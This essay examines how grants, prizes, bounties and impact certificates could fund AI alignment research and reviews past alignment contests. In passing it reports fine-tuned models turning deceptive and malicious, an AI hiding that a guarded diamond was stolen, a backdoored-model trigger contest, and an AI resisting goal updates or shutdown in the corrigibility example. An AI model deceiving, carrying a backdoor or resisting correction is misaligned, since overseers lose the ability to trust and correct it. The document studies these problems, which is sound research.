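# Using markets to fund and reward AI alignment research: prizes, bounties and tradable certificates

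## What alignment research is and how it is paid for now

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when nobody can check them closely. Governments, foundations and AI companies pay for most of it in advance, through grants and salaries. They could instead pay for results once they exist, for instance with a prize for solving a stated problem. Whether that would work better depends on what kind of economic good the research is and how much a funder can find out about the researchers.

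### Two examples of the work

Some alignment research is mathematics. AI systems increasingly produce answers that are too long or too difficult for a person to check, and one proposed remedy, called debate, has two AI systems argue over an answer while a human judges. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for such a debate and proves that honesty is a winning strategy under them. In the paper's running example, Alice defends a claim in a social science paper and Bob looks for flaws. The claim counts as true if more than half of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice asserts that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the true share is at most one half, so Alice has mislabelled at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from the two thirds that Alice listed, he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3)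 = 1/4 chance of finding a mislabelled one. Ten independent picks would expose her about 94% of the time.

If Alice had said that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false entry would overturn her argument, and Bob would have to read all fifty. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that her argument is this fragile. In the general version, a number s measures the fragility (it equals 4 in the two-thirds case), and Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/s at each step. If the debaters break the claim down d times before the human looks at anything, this lower bound becomes 1/s^d, so the debate has to run on the order of s^d times. Li and colleagues also proved that no other set of rules can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any problem debate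 can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's length.

Other alignment research is experimental. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to write computer code with security holes. The models went on to give malicious advice and act deceptively on matters unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code showed no such change, and neither did models trained on insecure code that came with a harmless educational purpose. The second result suggests that the insecure code alone did not cause the change. Other teams then studied the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared three versions of one model to test whether the narrow training erodes alignment from earlier training, while *Follow the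 Gradient* looked for a link between the harmful answers and the insecure-code examples in the training data.

### Why markets underpay for it

None of these later teams had to pay Betley and colleagues for the finding. A published research finding fits the economic definition of a public good well, because one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can shut others out. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard conclusion that companies and countries together spend too little on safety, since each can benefit from what others spend without contributing. The paper also notes some limits to this account. Computing power and skilled researchers are scarce private goods, intellectual property can hold a finding back for a time, and owners have a reason to keep some safety techniques secret because they also make systems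 more capable.

The benefits also go largely to people who are not customers. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim is harmed but has no contract with the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this case to illustrate that companies have little reason to fund research against harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It adds that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival.

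Customers willing to pay for a better-aligned system may be unable to recognise one. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes large business buyers who know that AI carries risk but lack the means to measure it, and sellers who have resorted to unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. The paper covers business risk in general, and the problem is probably worse for alignment, because ordinary use may not reveal the failures that worry researchers most. If buyers cannot tell which systems are well aligned, developers cannot charge more for better alignment, and they lose one commercial reason to fund the research.

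These problems affect exploratory work most. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) distinguishes marginal improvements to established training methods, which companies have pursued extensively, from primary research, which has large upfront costs and produces findings that spread to competitors. Public grants are the usual remedy for these problems in primary research. The paper also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have "more" or "much more" priority. The survey suggests that this opinion is widely shared, but it is only weak evidence of how large the shortfall is.

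### What firms earn from safer products

Companies spend money on safety for commercial reasons as well as out of conscience. A chatbot that invents a refund policy embarrasses the airline that deployed it, and whoever solves that problem will win customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model of an AI supply chain to work out how far this incentive goes.

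In the model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which might be travel agencies that want a chatbot for customer service. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the access fee and decides how much safety training to add, and finally the firms compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, and become rarer as the safety training data grow. A firm's cost per unit of output is

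c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the firm collects, n is the amount the provider collects, and ρ (between 0 and 1) measures how well the provider's data transfer to the firm's task. The exponent β sets how quickly accidents decline with more data, b is the size of the penalty for having too little data, and a is the cost that would remain after perfect training.

Competition pushes each firm to spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry, since a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The provider may spend too little, because its training helps every firm but it has to bargain for its fee and collects only part of the value it creates. Tsoy's formulas imply that, under a flat subscription fee and provided the firms still add some training of their own, the provider collects a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ))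 of the data that would be best for the industry, where φ is the provider's bargaining power. If φ and ρ are both one half (values chosen only for illustration), that is about a quarter of the ideal amount. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they don't because they bargain separately, which is the same public-good problem within a single supply chain.

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The model covers lower-impact errors whose frequency falls predictably as training data accumulate, and its main measure of welfare does not directly count harm to consumers. More importantly for research funding, "safety investment" in the model means buying more of a known treatment, such as extra training data, rather than looking for a new one. The model therefore gives good reason to expect that firms will pay to remove faults that cost them money, but no reason to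 expect that they would pay for a theorem about debate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, arguing that preventing rare and uncertain disasters gives a company no reliable competitive advantage. As signs of neglect, it cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling superhuman systems.

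### The grant as the baseline

Philanthropy and government fill part of the gap. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a public digest of funders, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give $1 billion in 2026. These figures are best guesses and cover all AI safety work, not just alignment research. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that outside safety groups such as Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Berger is describing his own organisation's grantees, but his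 remark fits what one would expect from the public-good argument.

The Alignment Project is an example of a competitive grant round. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched it in July 2025 with a coalition of other governments, foundations and companies. It drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's capability, and shortlisted 101. They then helped the shortlisted applicants refine their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. Funding totalled £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The winners include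 economists who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, and physicists who want to make the outcome of training more predictable.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the total. The company explains in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation can ensure safety and that it wants to support ideas people can pursue outside the leading laboratories. A strict free-rider would have kept the money, so the theory of public goods does not predict everything that companies do. Still, applicants depend on what funders decide each year. In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round for that summer, but the project's site now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

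In July 2026, Coefficient Giving made a much larger grant of $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus had launched a month earlier. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Berger calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". Both conditions concern inputs to the research, and the announcement ties none of the money to a theorem or an experimental result.

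Employers who pay researchers a salary, like grant-makers, pay for months of work whether or not it produces a proof. Of the debate researchers above, Brown-Cohen wrote as an employee of Google DeepMind and Irving as an employee of the UK AI Security Institute.

### What the grant-maker cannot see

Anyone who pays in advance has to choose people before knowing how good they are at the task. Applicants usually know more than reviewers about their own ability and the weak points in their plan, which economists call private information. Funders respond by looking at track records. The Alignment Project scored "team capability", and Resolution argued in its launch post that its scientific leaders' reputations would attract other strong theorists. Coefficient Giving took six weeks to go from first conversation to confirmed grant, so it presumably relied a good deal on what it already knew about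 the founders. Reputation is a sensible guide, but it favours people who already have one, and reviewers can't easily tell from an application whether a newcomer with an odd idea is gifted or mediocre.

After paying researchers, a funder cannot easily observe how hard they work, or whether they work on the promised problem instead of something easier to publish. This is moral hazard, in which a paid party acts in its own interest where the payer cannot see what it does. In many trades the result shows how well the party worked, but in research it often does not, because failure is the usual outcome. Resolution describes its programme as a portfolio of bets "all of which could fail". Suppose a diligent team has a 10% chance of solving a problem, a lazy team has a 2% chance, and the funder initially thinks a team is equally likely to be either. After a failure, the funder should put the probability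 that the team was diligent at about 48%, barely below the initial 50%. After a success, the figure is 83%.

Economists distinguish push funding, which is paid before the work is done, from pull funding, which is paid only once a result exists. Grants and salaries are push funding. Pull funding lets researchers, who know the most about their own ability and effort, decide whether an attempt is worth making. But they also bear the risk of failure and need other income while they work, and the funder has to judge what the finished work is worth, which is difficult.

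Four main market instruments can fund alignment research. A prize rewards the best or first result that meets an announced aim, or finished work that judges consider excellent. The Corrigibility Research Fund has applied this idea to alignment. A bounty is a standing offer to pay for every valid item of a stated kind, such as each flaw someone reports in a system. An advance purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy a specified product at a stated price if someone develops it. An impact certificate is a tradable claim on whatever reward a project later receives for the good it did, so an investor can pay the researchers early and collect the reward in their place.

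## Prizes: the economics of paying for a result

A sponsor can set a target and pay the first person to reach it. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a craft that could carry a person to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for an algorithm that would predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. A sponsor can also set a date and pay for the best entry received by then, as most architecture competitions do. Or it can reward work that researchers finished without any announced target, as the Nobel committees do. In *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests*, Windham classes target prizes and best-entry contests as inducement prizes, and awards for past work as recognition prizes.

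A sponsor that offers a prize for meeting a target knows what it would be paying for, but not when or whether anyone will achieve it. A best-entry contest ends on a known date, but the best entry may be poor, and the sponsor still has to pay for it unless the rules set a minimum standard. Awards for past work don't require the sponsor to describe the result in advance, which helps in a young field. However, a researcher choosing a problem today can only guess what the judges will value in five years.

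### When a prize beats a grant or a patent

The choice between prizes and patents depends mainly on what the sponsor knows. *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) was the first formal analysis of this, and *Intellectual Property* (Gallini and Scotchmer, 2002) reviewed the theory that followed. If a public sponsor knows the value and cost of every project, it should choose the projects with the largest net benefit and pay for them on delivery. Patents could also induce these inventions, but the holders would charge for their use, and some people who would have benefited would go without. Patents work better when firms know much more than the sponsor about an invention's value, because an inventor who pursues a useless idea earns nothing and no official has to judge the idea in advance. If the sponsor knows what the result is worth, a prize can motivate inventors as well as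 a patent does, without the charge for use.

Patents are of little use for alignment research because nobody can patent a theorem about debate, and a researcher who charged developers for a safer training method would discourage them from using it. The practical choice is usually between a prize and a grant. Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, argue that prizes suit a sponsor who can specify its need but does not know which technology will meet it. They add that a prize guarantees the first successful inventor a minimum return, so the sponsor takes on some of the risk that the research will not be profitable. But a team that fails still gets nothing.

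OscarD (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, adds that the winner should be hard to predict, since otherwise the sponsor could fund that team directly, and that a solution should be easy to check. A mathematical proof is much easier to check than a policy proposal. OscarD also notes that a sponsor can keep its money invested until somebody wins, which could more than double the funds available if returns are very high. This benefits the sponsor, but the researchers waiting for the money probably find it harder to raise capital than a foundation does.

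A grant works partly like a prize for researchers who expect to apply again. Gallini and Scotchmer note that the US National Institutes of Health pay researchers in advance and do not withhold money if a project fails, yet researchers rarely take the money without doing the work, because future grants depend on past success. This reduces moral hazard among established researchers, but it doesn't help a funder choose between newcomers.

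### A worked example of entry

Suppose a foundation offers $250,000 for a proof. Each team that tries has to spend $60,000 and has a 30% chance of success, independently of the others. If several teams succeed, a lottery decides which of them gets the money. With n teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^n, so each team can expect to win

250,000 × (1 − 0.7^n) / n

| Teams | Chance of a solution | Expected winnings per team | Expected profit per team |
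|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $75,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 51% | $63,750 | $3,750 |
| 3 | 65.7% | $54,750 | −$5,250 |

Two teams enter and a third stays out. The two spend $120,000 in total, and the foundation pays out $127,500 on average. If the foundation had known both teams, it could have given each a $60,000 grant and had the same 51% chance of a solution for $7,500 less. But it might have chosen two teams with a 10% chance each, and the same $120,000 in grants would then have produced a solution only 19% of the time. Those teams would not enter for the prize, because even a lone team with those odds could expect to win only $25,000. The prize therefore helps with selection, which reviewers find difficult, as long as the teams judge their own chances correctly.

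The example also shows how prizes lead to duplicated effort. The second team raises the chance of a solution by only 21 percentage points, because 9% of the time both teams succeed and one proof is redundant. If the proof is worth exactly $250,000 to the world, the second team adds $52,500 of expected value at a cost of $60,000. It enters anyway, since some of its winnings come at the first team's expense. If the proof is worth $1 million, too few teams enter. A third team would add $147,000 of expected value for its $60,000, but it would not enter unless the foundation raised the prize to about $274,000.

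For these reasons, Gallini and Scotchmer recommend a prize equal to the social value of the result only where a single firm is qualified to do the work. With several firms, they conclude the sponsor should combine fixed payments with prizes tailored to each firm's efficiency, which requires a lot of negotiation. Real contests can also waste more than the example suggests, because rivals who keep their progress secret repeat one another's intermediate steps. OscarD proposes smaller prizes for partial results, on condition that the winners share those results.

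### Researchers who cannot afford to lose

So far the teams have cared only about their average winnings, but a researcher who lives on savings also has to think about what happens if she loses. Suppose that she has $80,000 and that her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, so that going from $20,000 to $40,000 matters as much to her as going from $40,000 to $80,000. She has no rivals. If she enters and fails, she has $20,000 left; if she wins, she has $270,000. On average she would end up with $95,000, which is more than she has now. But her expected utility is

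0.7 × ln(20,000) + 0.3 × ln(270,000)

which equals the utility of having about $43,700 for certain. She keeps her $80,000 and stays out.

The foundation would have to raise the prize to about $2 million to get her to enter. It could instead wait for a richer researcher, since someone with the same preferences and savings above roughly $365,000 would accept the original offer. A prize on its own therefore selects partly for wealth, or for having an employer who will pay the bills. Someone with $30,000 could not start without a loan, and a lender would find her ability and effort as hard to judge as a grant-maker would.

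If the foundation pays $40,000 of her costs up front, a prize of about $96,500 is enough to persuade her, instead of $2 million. The foundation's expected cost falls from about $600,000 to about $69,000. This saving is the strongest economic argument for combining push and pull funding, which OscarD also suggests. But the foundation again has to decide who deserves an advance, and some applicants may want only the $40,000. Impact certificates would pass the risk to an outside investor instead.

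### How many contestants to admit

In the entry example, every team spent the same amount, but contestants can usually choose how hard to work, and they may do less if they have many rivals. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, modelled a best-entry contest in which firms pay for repeated random draws of an innovation and submit their best one. In the model, open entry attracts too many firms and each does too little research, so the sponsor does better by limiting their number.

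Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, found that the best number of competitors is two for a large class of contests. In the simplest version, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total research. If n identical firms compete, each spends the prize multiplied by (n − 1)/n². With a $240,000 prize, two firms spend $60,000 each and four firms spend $45,000 each. Four firms therefore do more research in total ($180,000 against $120,000), but the sponsor could get the same amount from two by raising the prize to $360,000 and recovering the extra money through entry fees. Only two firms would then pay the fixed costs of setting up a project. Two is the minimum because a single firm could win with almost no effort.

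This argument relies on the sponsor being able to charge for entry, and it would be odd for a philanthropist to charge alignment researchers. It also gives little weight to variety. If nobody knows which approach will work, a sponsor may want many people to try even if each tries less hard.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied 9,661 software contests on TopCoder, a platform on which elite programmers compete. Adding competitors reduced contestants' effort but made it more likely that somebody would find an exceptionally good solution. The loss of effort outweighed this benefit when problems had little uncertainty, but extra competitors improved the overall result when problems were highly uncertain. Extra competitors also reduced effort less when problems were more uncertain.

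Adding entrants helps more when the quality of entries is more uncertain. If scores are normally distributed, going from two entrants to ten raises the expected best score by almost one standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the gain is about 2 points, which would not make up for a 5-point drop caused by weaker effort. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the gain is nearly 20 points and easily outweighs the same drop. Exploratory alignment research looks more like the second case, so the evidence favours fairly open entry there. That evidence is indirect, though, because writing a program for a contest takes much less time and money than a research project, and the time and money needed to enter matter a great deal in the example of the two teams above.

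### Splitting the prize and hiding progress

The sponsor also has to decide how to divide the money. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, asked how to split a fixed budget to get the most total effort from contestants who know their own ability but not their rivals'. If each extra unit of effort is no harder than the one before, the sponsor should offer a single prize. If extra effort gets harder, several prizes may be better. A second prize encourages weaker contestants, but it gives the strongest less to lose by missing first place, so they may work less. This matters less if the strongest are already close to their limit. The theory assumes that contestants are risk-neutral, so it probably understates the case for several prizes when contestants are people like the researcher with $80,000. Total effort is also not always the right aim, since a sponsor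 who wants one proof gains little from many serious attempts that fail.

Alignment researchers often do not know whether a problem has a solution. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) studied contests with this uncertainty, where a rival's failure is some evidence that no solution exists. They found that the sponsor can sometimes do better by keeping results secret until the end and dividing the prize equally among everyone who has succeeded by then.

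A numerical example illustrates their two-period model. Suppose two teams compete for $240,000, and there is a 50% chance that the problem is solvable. Each attempt costs $20,000 and, if the problem is solvable, succeeds half the time. Under the usual rules, the sponsor announces every success and the first team to succeed takes the whole prize, or the teams split it if both succeed in the same round. Both teams try in the first round. If both fail, each learns that the other has failed, and the probability that the problem is solvable drops to 20%. Success in the second round would bring a team $180,000 on average, allowing for a possible tie. A second attempt is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $180,000 = $18,000, which is less than it costs, so both teams give up. The contest produces a solution 37.5% of the time.

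If the sponsor instead hides the results and splits the prize between the teams that succeed, a team that has failed once knows only about its own failure, so it puts the probability that the problem is solvable at one third. If the team then succeeds, its rival has a 75% chance of also succeeding at some point, so the team's expected share of the prize is $150,000. A second attempt is therefore worth 1/3 × 1/2 × $150,000 = $25,000, which is enough for the team to carry on, and the chance of a solution rises to about 47%.

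| Rules of the contest | Value of a second attempt after failing once |
|---|---|
| Results announced, first winner takes all | $18,000 |
| Results announced, winners share | $18,000 |
| Results hidden, first winner takes all | $15,000 |
| Results hidden, winners share | $25,000 |

When the sponsor announces results, the values apply after both teams have failed. Sharing the prize does not help on its own, because two teams that know they have both failed are just as pessimistic as before. Hiding the results on its own makes things worse, because each team has to worry that its rival has already won. With both changes, a team is encouraged by the possibility that its rival has succeeded, because that would mean the problem is solvable and half the prize is still available.

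More generally, Halac and colleagues proved that hidden results and equal sharing are best when every team would keep working even if it knew that all its rivals had succeeded. If a team would not work for half the prize, the usual rules are best. The proof covers contests in which an earlier success never earns less than a later one. It also assumes that the sponsor needs only one success, and that the teams are risk-neutral and equally unsure whether the problem can be solved. If the problem is certainly solvable, or if the teams' approaches are unrelated, there is no reason to hide results. Even where hiding works, some teams will spend money on a problem that someone else has already solved.

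### What past prizes can and cannot tell us

Advocates of prizes often point to famous successes. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022) lists prizes for specific technical or intellectual goals, from the British government's reward for finding longitude at sea to the $1 million Millennium Problems in mathematics. The dataset took 10 to 12 hours to research, and AI Impacts labelled it incomplete. Apart from a group of *Daily Mail* aviation prizes with mixed outcomes, it covers 18 prizes. AI Impacts lists seven of these as awarded, 11 as still open, and none as expired or abandoned.

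Such a list probably leaves out many failures. The $30 million Google Lunar X Prize for landing a private spacecraft on the Moon ended in 2018 without a winner. Spain, Holland and Venice offered rewards for finding longitude before Britain did, and nobody solved the problem for them. Nobody officially won Britain's prize either, though Parliament made a separate payment to the clockmaker John Harrison in 1773, almost 60 years after the original offer. Brennan and colleagues compiled a larger set of 66 prizes, and they too warn that it may not be representative.

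A complete list would still not show what would have happened without the prizes. The only solved Millennium Problem in AI Impacts' list is the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman posted his proof in 2002 and 2003, after years of work, and turned down the million dollars when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered it in 2010, so it is hard to believe that he did it for the money. The X Prize Foundation cancelled its $10 million genome-sequencing prize in 2013 because companies were already making sequencing faster and cheaper without it. If the foundation had kept the prize open a little longer, AI Impacts' list might have included another success.

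Sponsors also tend to choose problems that people already care about, and winners often have other reasons to solve them. Brennan and colleagues list the intellectual property terms for 21 prizes. Sponsors required the winner to transfer the rights to the invention in only four, asked for a licence in fourteen, and asked for neither in three. A winner could therefore often earn money from the invention as well as from the prize. Newell and Wilson (2005), in *Technology Prizes for Climate Change Mitigation*, read the historical record favourably but stress that success depends on proper design. They may well be right, but a list of past prizes cannot show whether a prize succeeded because it was well designed or because the problem was about to be solved anyway. Nor can it show what the contestants would otherwise have worked on.

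To estimate the effect of prizes, one needs to compare similar fields with and without them, where the prizes were assigned for reasons unrelated to how promising each field was. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) came close to this in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, using competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. For part of this period, the society rotated its prizes between categories of farm technology on a fixed schedule, so it could not pick whichever category was making rapid progress. Brunt and colleagues found that prizes led to many more entries and improved the quality of patents from the same period, especially under the rotation scheme. They concluded that the prizes had not merely drawn inventors away from other work.

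This is much better evidence than a list of successes, and it suggests that prizes can increase innovation. But medals had more effect than cash, and makers of farm machinery could use a medal to sell their machines. An alignment researcher with a new proof usually has nothing to sell, though recognition might still help her get a job or a grant. The size of the effect in Victorian agriculture is therefore a poor guide to what a cash prize would achieve in alignment research.

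## Prizes offered for alignment research and what they produced

Alignment researchers have run cash contests since 2017, and these provide more direct evidence than the Victorian prizes for farm machinery. The sums were small and nobody designed the contests as experiments, but the results show how many people entered, what the judges were willing to pay for and, for the older contests, what became of the winning work.

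### Contests from 2017 to 2023

The AI Alignment Prize rewarded the recent alignment work that its organisers thought was best. Anyone could enter, with work on any alignment problem. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *AI alignment prize winners and next round*, reported more than 40 entries in the first two months. They had planned to give away $5,000 but liked the entries so much that they paid a total of $15,000 to six winners. Scott Garrabrant won the largest award for a classification of the ways a measure fails once people optimise for it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) developed it into a paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

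The organisers held three more rounds, each with fewer entries than the last, and closed the prize in early 2019. In the final round they split the money between Alexander Turner's method for penalising an AI for side effects and *Embedded Agency*, in which Garrabrant and Abram Demski discussed agents that are part of the world they reason about. Garrabrant and Demski already worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that would probably have paid for the work anyway. Turner was a doctoral student new to the field, and he went on to make a career in it.

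In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano had founded, posed a much narrower question. Suppose an AI guards a diamond and can predict what the security cameras will show. A thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over a lens, so the footage looks fine, but the AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone. ARC wanted a training method that would get the AI to report this, a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. The obvious method, rewarding correct answers in cases that people can check, could fail because an AI could get all those cases right by predicting what a person would believe after watching the footage. That AI would say that the stolen diamond is safe.

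ARC judged a proposal by looking for a case in which it would fail. For instance, a contestant might suggest favouring simple procedures for answering questions, on the theory that honesty is simpler than imitating a human viewer. ARC could reply that the AI might represent the vault so differently from a person that translating its knowledge would take more computation than imitating the viewer. A proposal could win by handling the counterexamples ARC had already described, even if ARC then thought of a new one. According to *ELK prize results* (2022), ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem. ARC's researchers later concentrated on a different approach, trying to make informal arguments about neural networks mathematically precise.

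The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize asked for evidence instead of proposals. They wanted tasks at which language models get worse as they get larger, since models usually improve with size. They offered a grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. Contestants submitted sets of test questions, which the organisers ran on models of increasing size. In one winning task, the model had to treat π as equal to 462 and give its first digit. Larger models were more likely to ignore the instruction and answer 3. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) reports 99 submissions and 11 third prizes, worth $55,000 in total. The judges awarded no grand or second prizes.

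Several of the winning trends did not last. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 tasks on larger models trained with five times as much computation. Performance kept getting worse on only four tasks, while on six it fell and then recovered. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described a similar recovery on a task in which the model judges whether a bet was sensible given the odds, whatever the outcome. These reversals weakened the case that such failures would grow with scale. Other researchers could discover them only because the winning entries were test questions that anyone could run on a new model. No comparable test exists for most of the proposals that ARC paid for.

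AI Alignment Awards ran two contests between November 2022 and May 2023, with funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). One was on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. For example, an agent trained on a game where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level may learn to run right and ignore the coin. The other was on how to ensure that a powerful AI lets people shut it down. The organisers wanted entries mainly from people who had never done alignment research. Entries were 500-word summaries, and the senior judges were the researchers Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco, Nate Soares and John Wentworth. In an early version of the rules, half the marks were for explaining how a proposal would address a core problem or otherwise advance the field, and half were for understanding the problem and admitting the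 proposal's limitations.

AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions and awarded five honourable mentions of $1,000 and seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for an analysis of why systems come to pursue something that merely correlates with the intended goal. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who had previously worked on population ethics, also won. He later published a paper on the shutdown problem in a philosophy journal and continued to work on the problem.

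### Why nobody won the top prizes

All three contests from 2022 and 2023 advertised a top prize that the judges never paid.

| Contest | Entries | Top prize offered | Largest prize paid | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 197 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 99 | $100,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | $100,000 | $16,000 | $57,000 to $101,000 |

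The range for AI Alignment Awards follows from its smallest and largest prizes and the $11,000 that Ruthenis received.

Sponsors did not have to pay for breakthroughs that had not happened, which is one of the main attractions of pull funding. The lack of a breakthrough does not necessarily mean the contests failed. Researchers living on grants and salaries did not solve these problems either, and AI Alignment Awards told newcomers that it did not expect a full solution from them. The average entry earned about $1,400 in ARC's contest and less than $900 in the other two. That might satisfy someone who spends a weekend on an idea, but it would not pay for a year of research, so it is not surprising that the contests mostly attracted sketches and test questions.

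Some researchers also doubted that the contests would appeal to experts. When AI Alignment Awards announced its judges, a commenter complained that the judges had hardly any first-author papers at leading machine learning conferences. Sam Bowman, who was helping to run the Inverse Scaling Prize, agreed that large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from a small community would look suspicious to established researchers. AI Alignment Awards replied that few people had thought seriously about these problems, which were not yet defined well enough for precise marking. The judges included the lead authors of important papers on each topic, but someone outside their circle would have struggled to predict what they would reward.

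A sponsor can avoid this difficulty by setting a puzzle whose answer it already knows. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did this with a $50,000 contest. They released a model with a backdoor, meaning it had been trained to behave differently when its input contained a hidden trigger, and contestants had to find the trigger. Nobody has to trust the judges' taste, since a contestant has either found the trigger or not. But solving such a puzzle is only indirect progress on alignment. A method that finds one planted trigger may not find a fault that arose by accident, especially if contestants relied on guessing what the sponsor would plant. The sponsor would learn more if it also tested the winning method on models the contestants had never seen.

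### The Corrigibility Research Fund

A system is corrigible if it does not resist correction or shutdown. In mid-2026 Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, became the unpaid manager of a new fund for work on corrigibility. The donor Peter McCluskey promised the fund at least $200,000 for the year, about half for grants and half for prizes. Unlike the earlier contests, the prizes have no entry form. Harms looks for good papers and posts, and anyone can recommend one to him.

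*Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) announced $48,000 of awards at the end of September, on top of $27,000 in July. The money went to about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams. Harms hopes to award more than $60,000 in December. He chose the winners himself and described the awards as more "ad-hoc" than he would like. He left out some of the most important thinkers on corrigibility, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, because he preferred to spend a modest budget on less established people.

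He gave $14,000 to Rubi Hudson for what he considered perhaps the clearest advance of the past year. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses the problem that an AI usually achieves its current goal better if nobody changes that goal. Suppose an AI expects a reward of 10 if it keeps its current goal and 4 if its developers update it, and that blocking the update would reduce its reward by 1. Blocking leaves it with 9, so it does better by resisting. Hudson's method has the AI predict the reward it would get if it could block the update without that loss, which is 10, and gives it that amount when it accepts the update. Blocking still brings only 9, so the AI no longer gains by resisting. According to the version presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, the method works for nearly any goal without sacrificing performance.

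This is a serious piece of work, but the prize did not cause it. Hudson finished the paper in October 2025, months before the fund existed. The same must be true of much of the other work Harms rewarded, since he considered papers from the last few years. Awards like these can affect only what researchers do next, and only if they expect more awards to follow. Harms hopes the prizes will become regular, predictable and large, but he can't guarantee the fund will continue. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the fund will still exist when she finishes her paper and, if so, a 20% chance of winning $14,000. The prize is then worth $1,400 to her on average, about as much as an entry in ARC's contest.

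The fund also held an ordinary grant round, which can be compared with the prizes because Harms judged both. More than 100 people and groups together applied for about $2.5 million, and Harms funded eight projects for $132,000. The grants averaged $16,500, whereas the July and September prizes averaged about $6,000 per team. Harms read every application and used an AI model, Claude, to check his first impressions. He also held video calls with the finalists he was least sure about.

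The grants reached people whom a prize for existing work would have missed. The recipients include an undergraduate, a palliative care doctor and the founder of a robotics company who is moving into alignment. Several had sent Harms early proposals that he found unconvincing, then came back with much better ones after he commented. Harms acknowledges that the grants may still produce little of value. With the prizes, by contrast, he could read the finished work before he paid for it, and nobody had to write an application that would probably be rejected. If each grant application took three hours, the unsuccessful applicants spent more than 270 hours in total.

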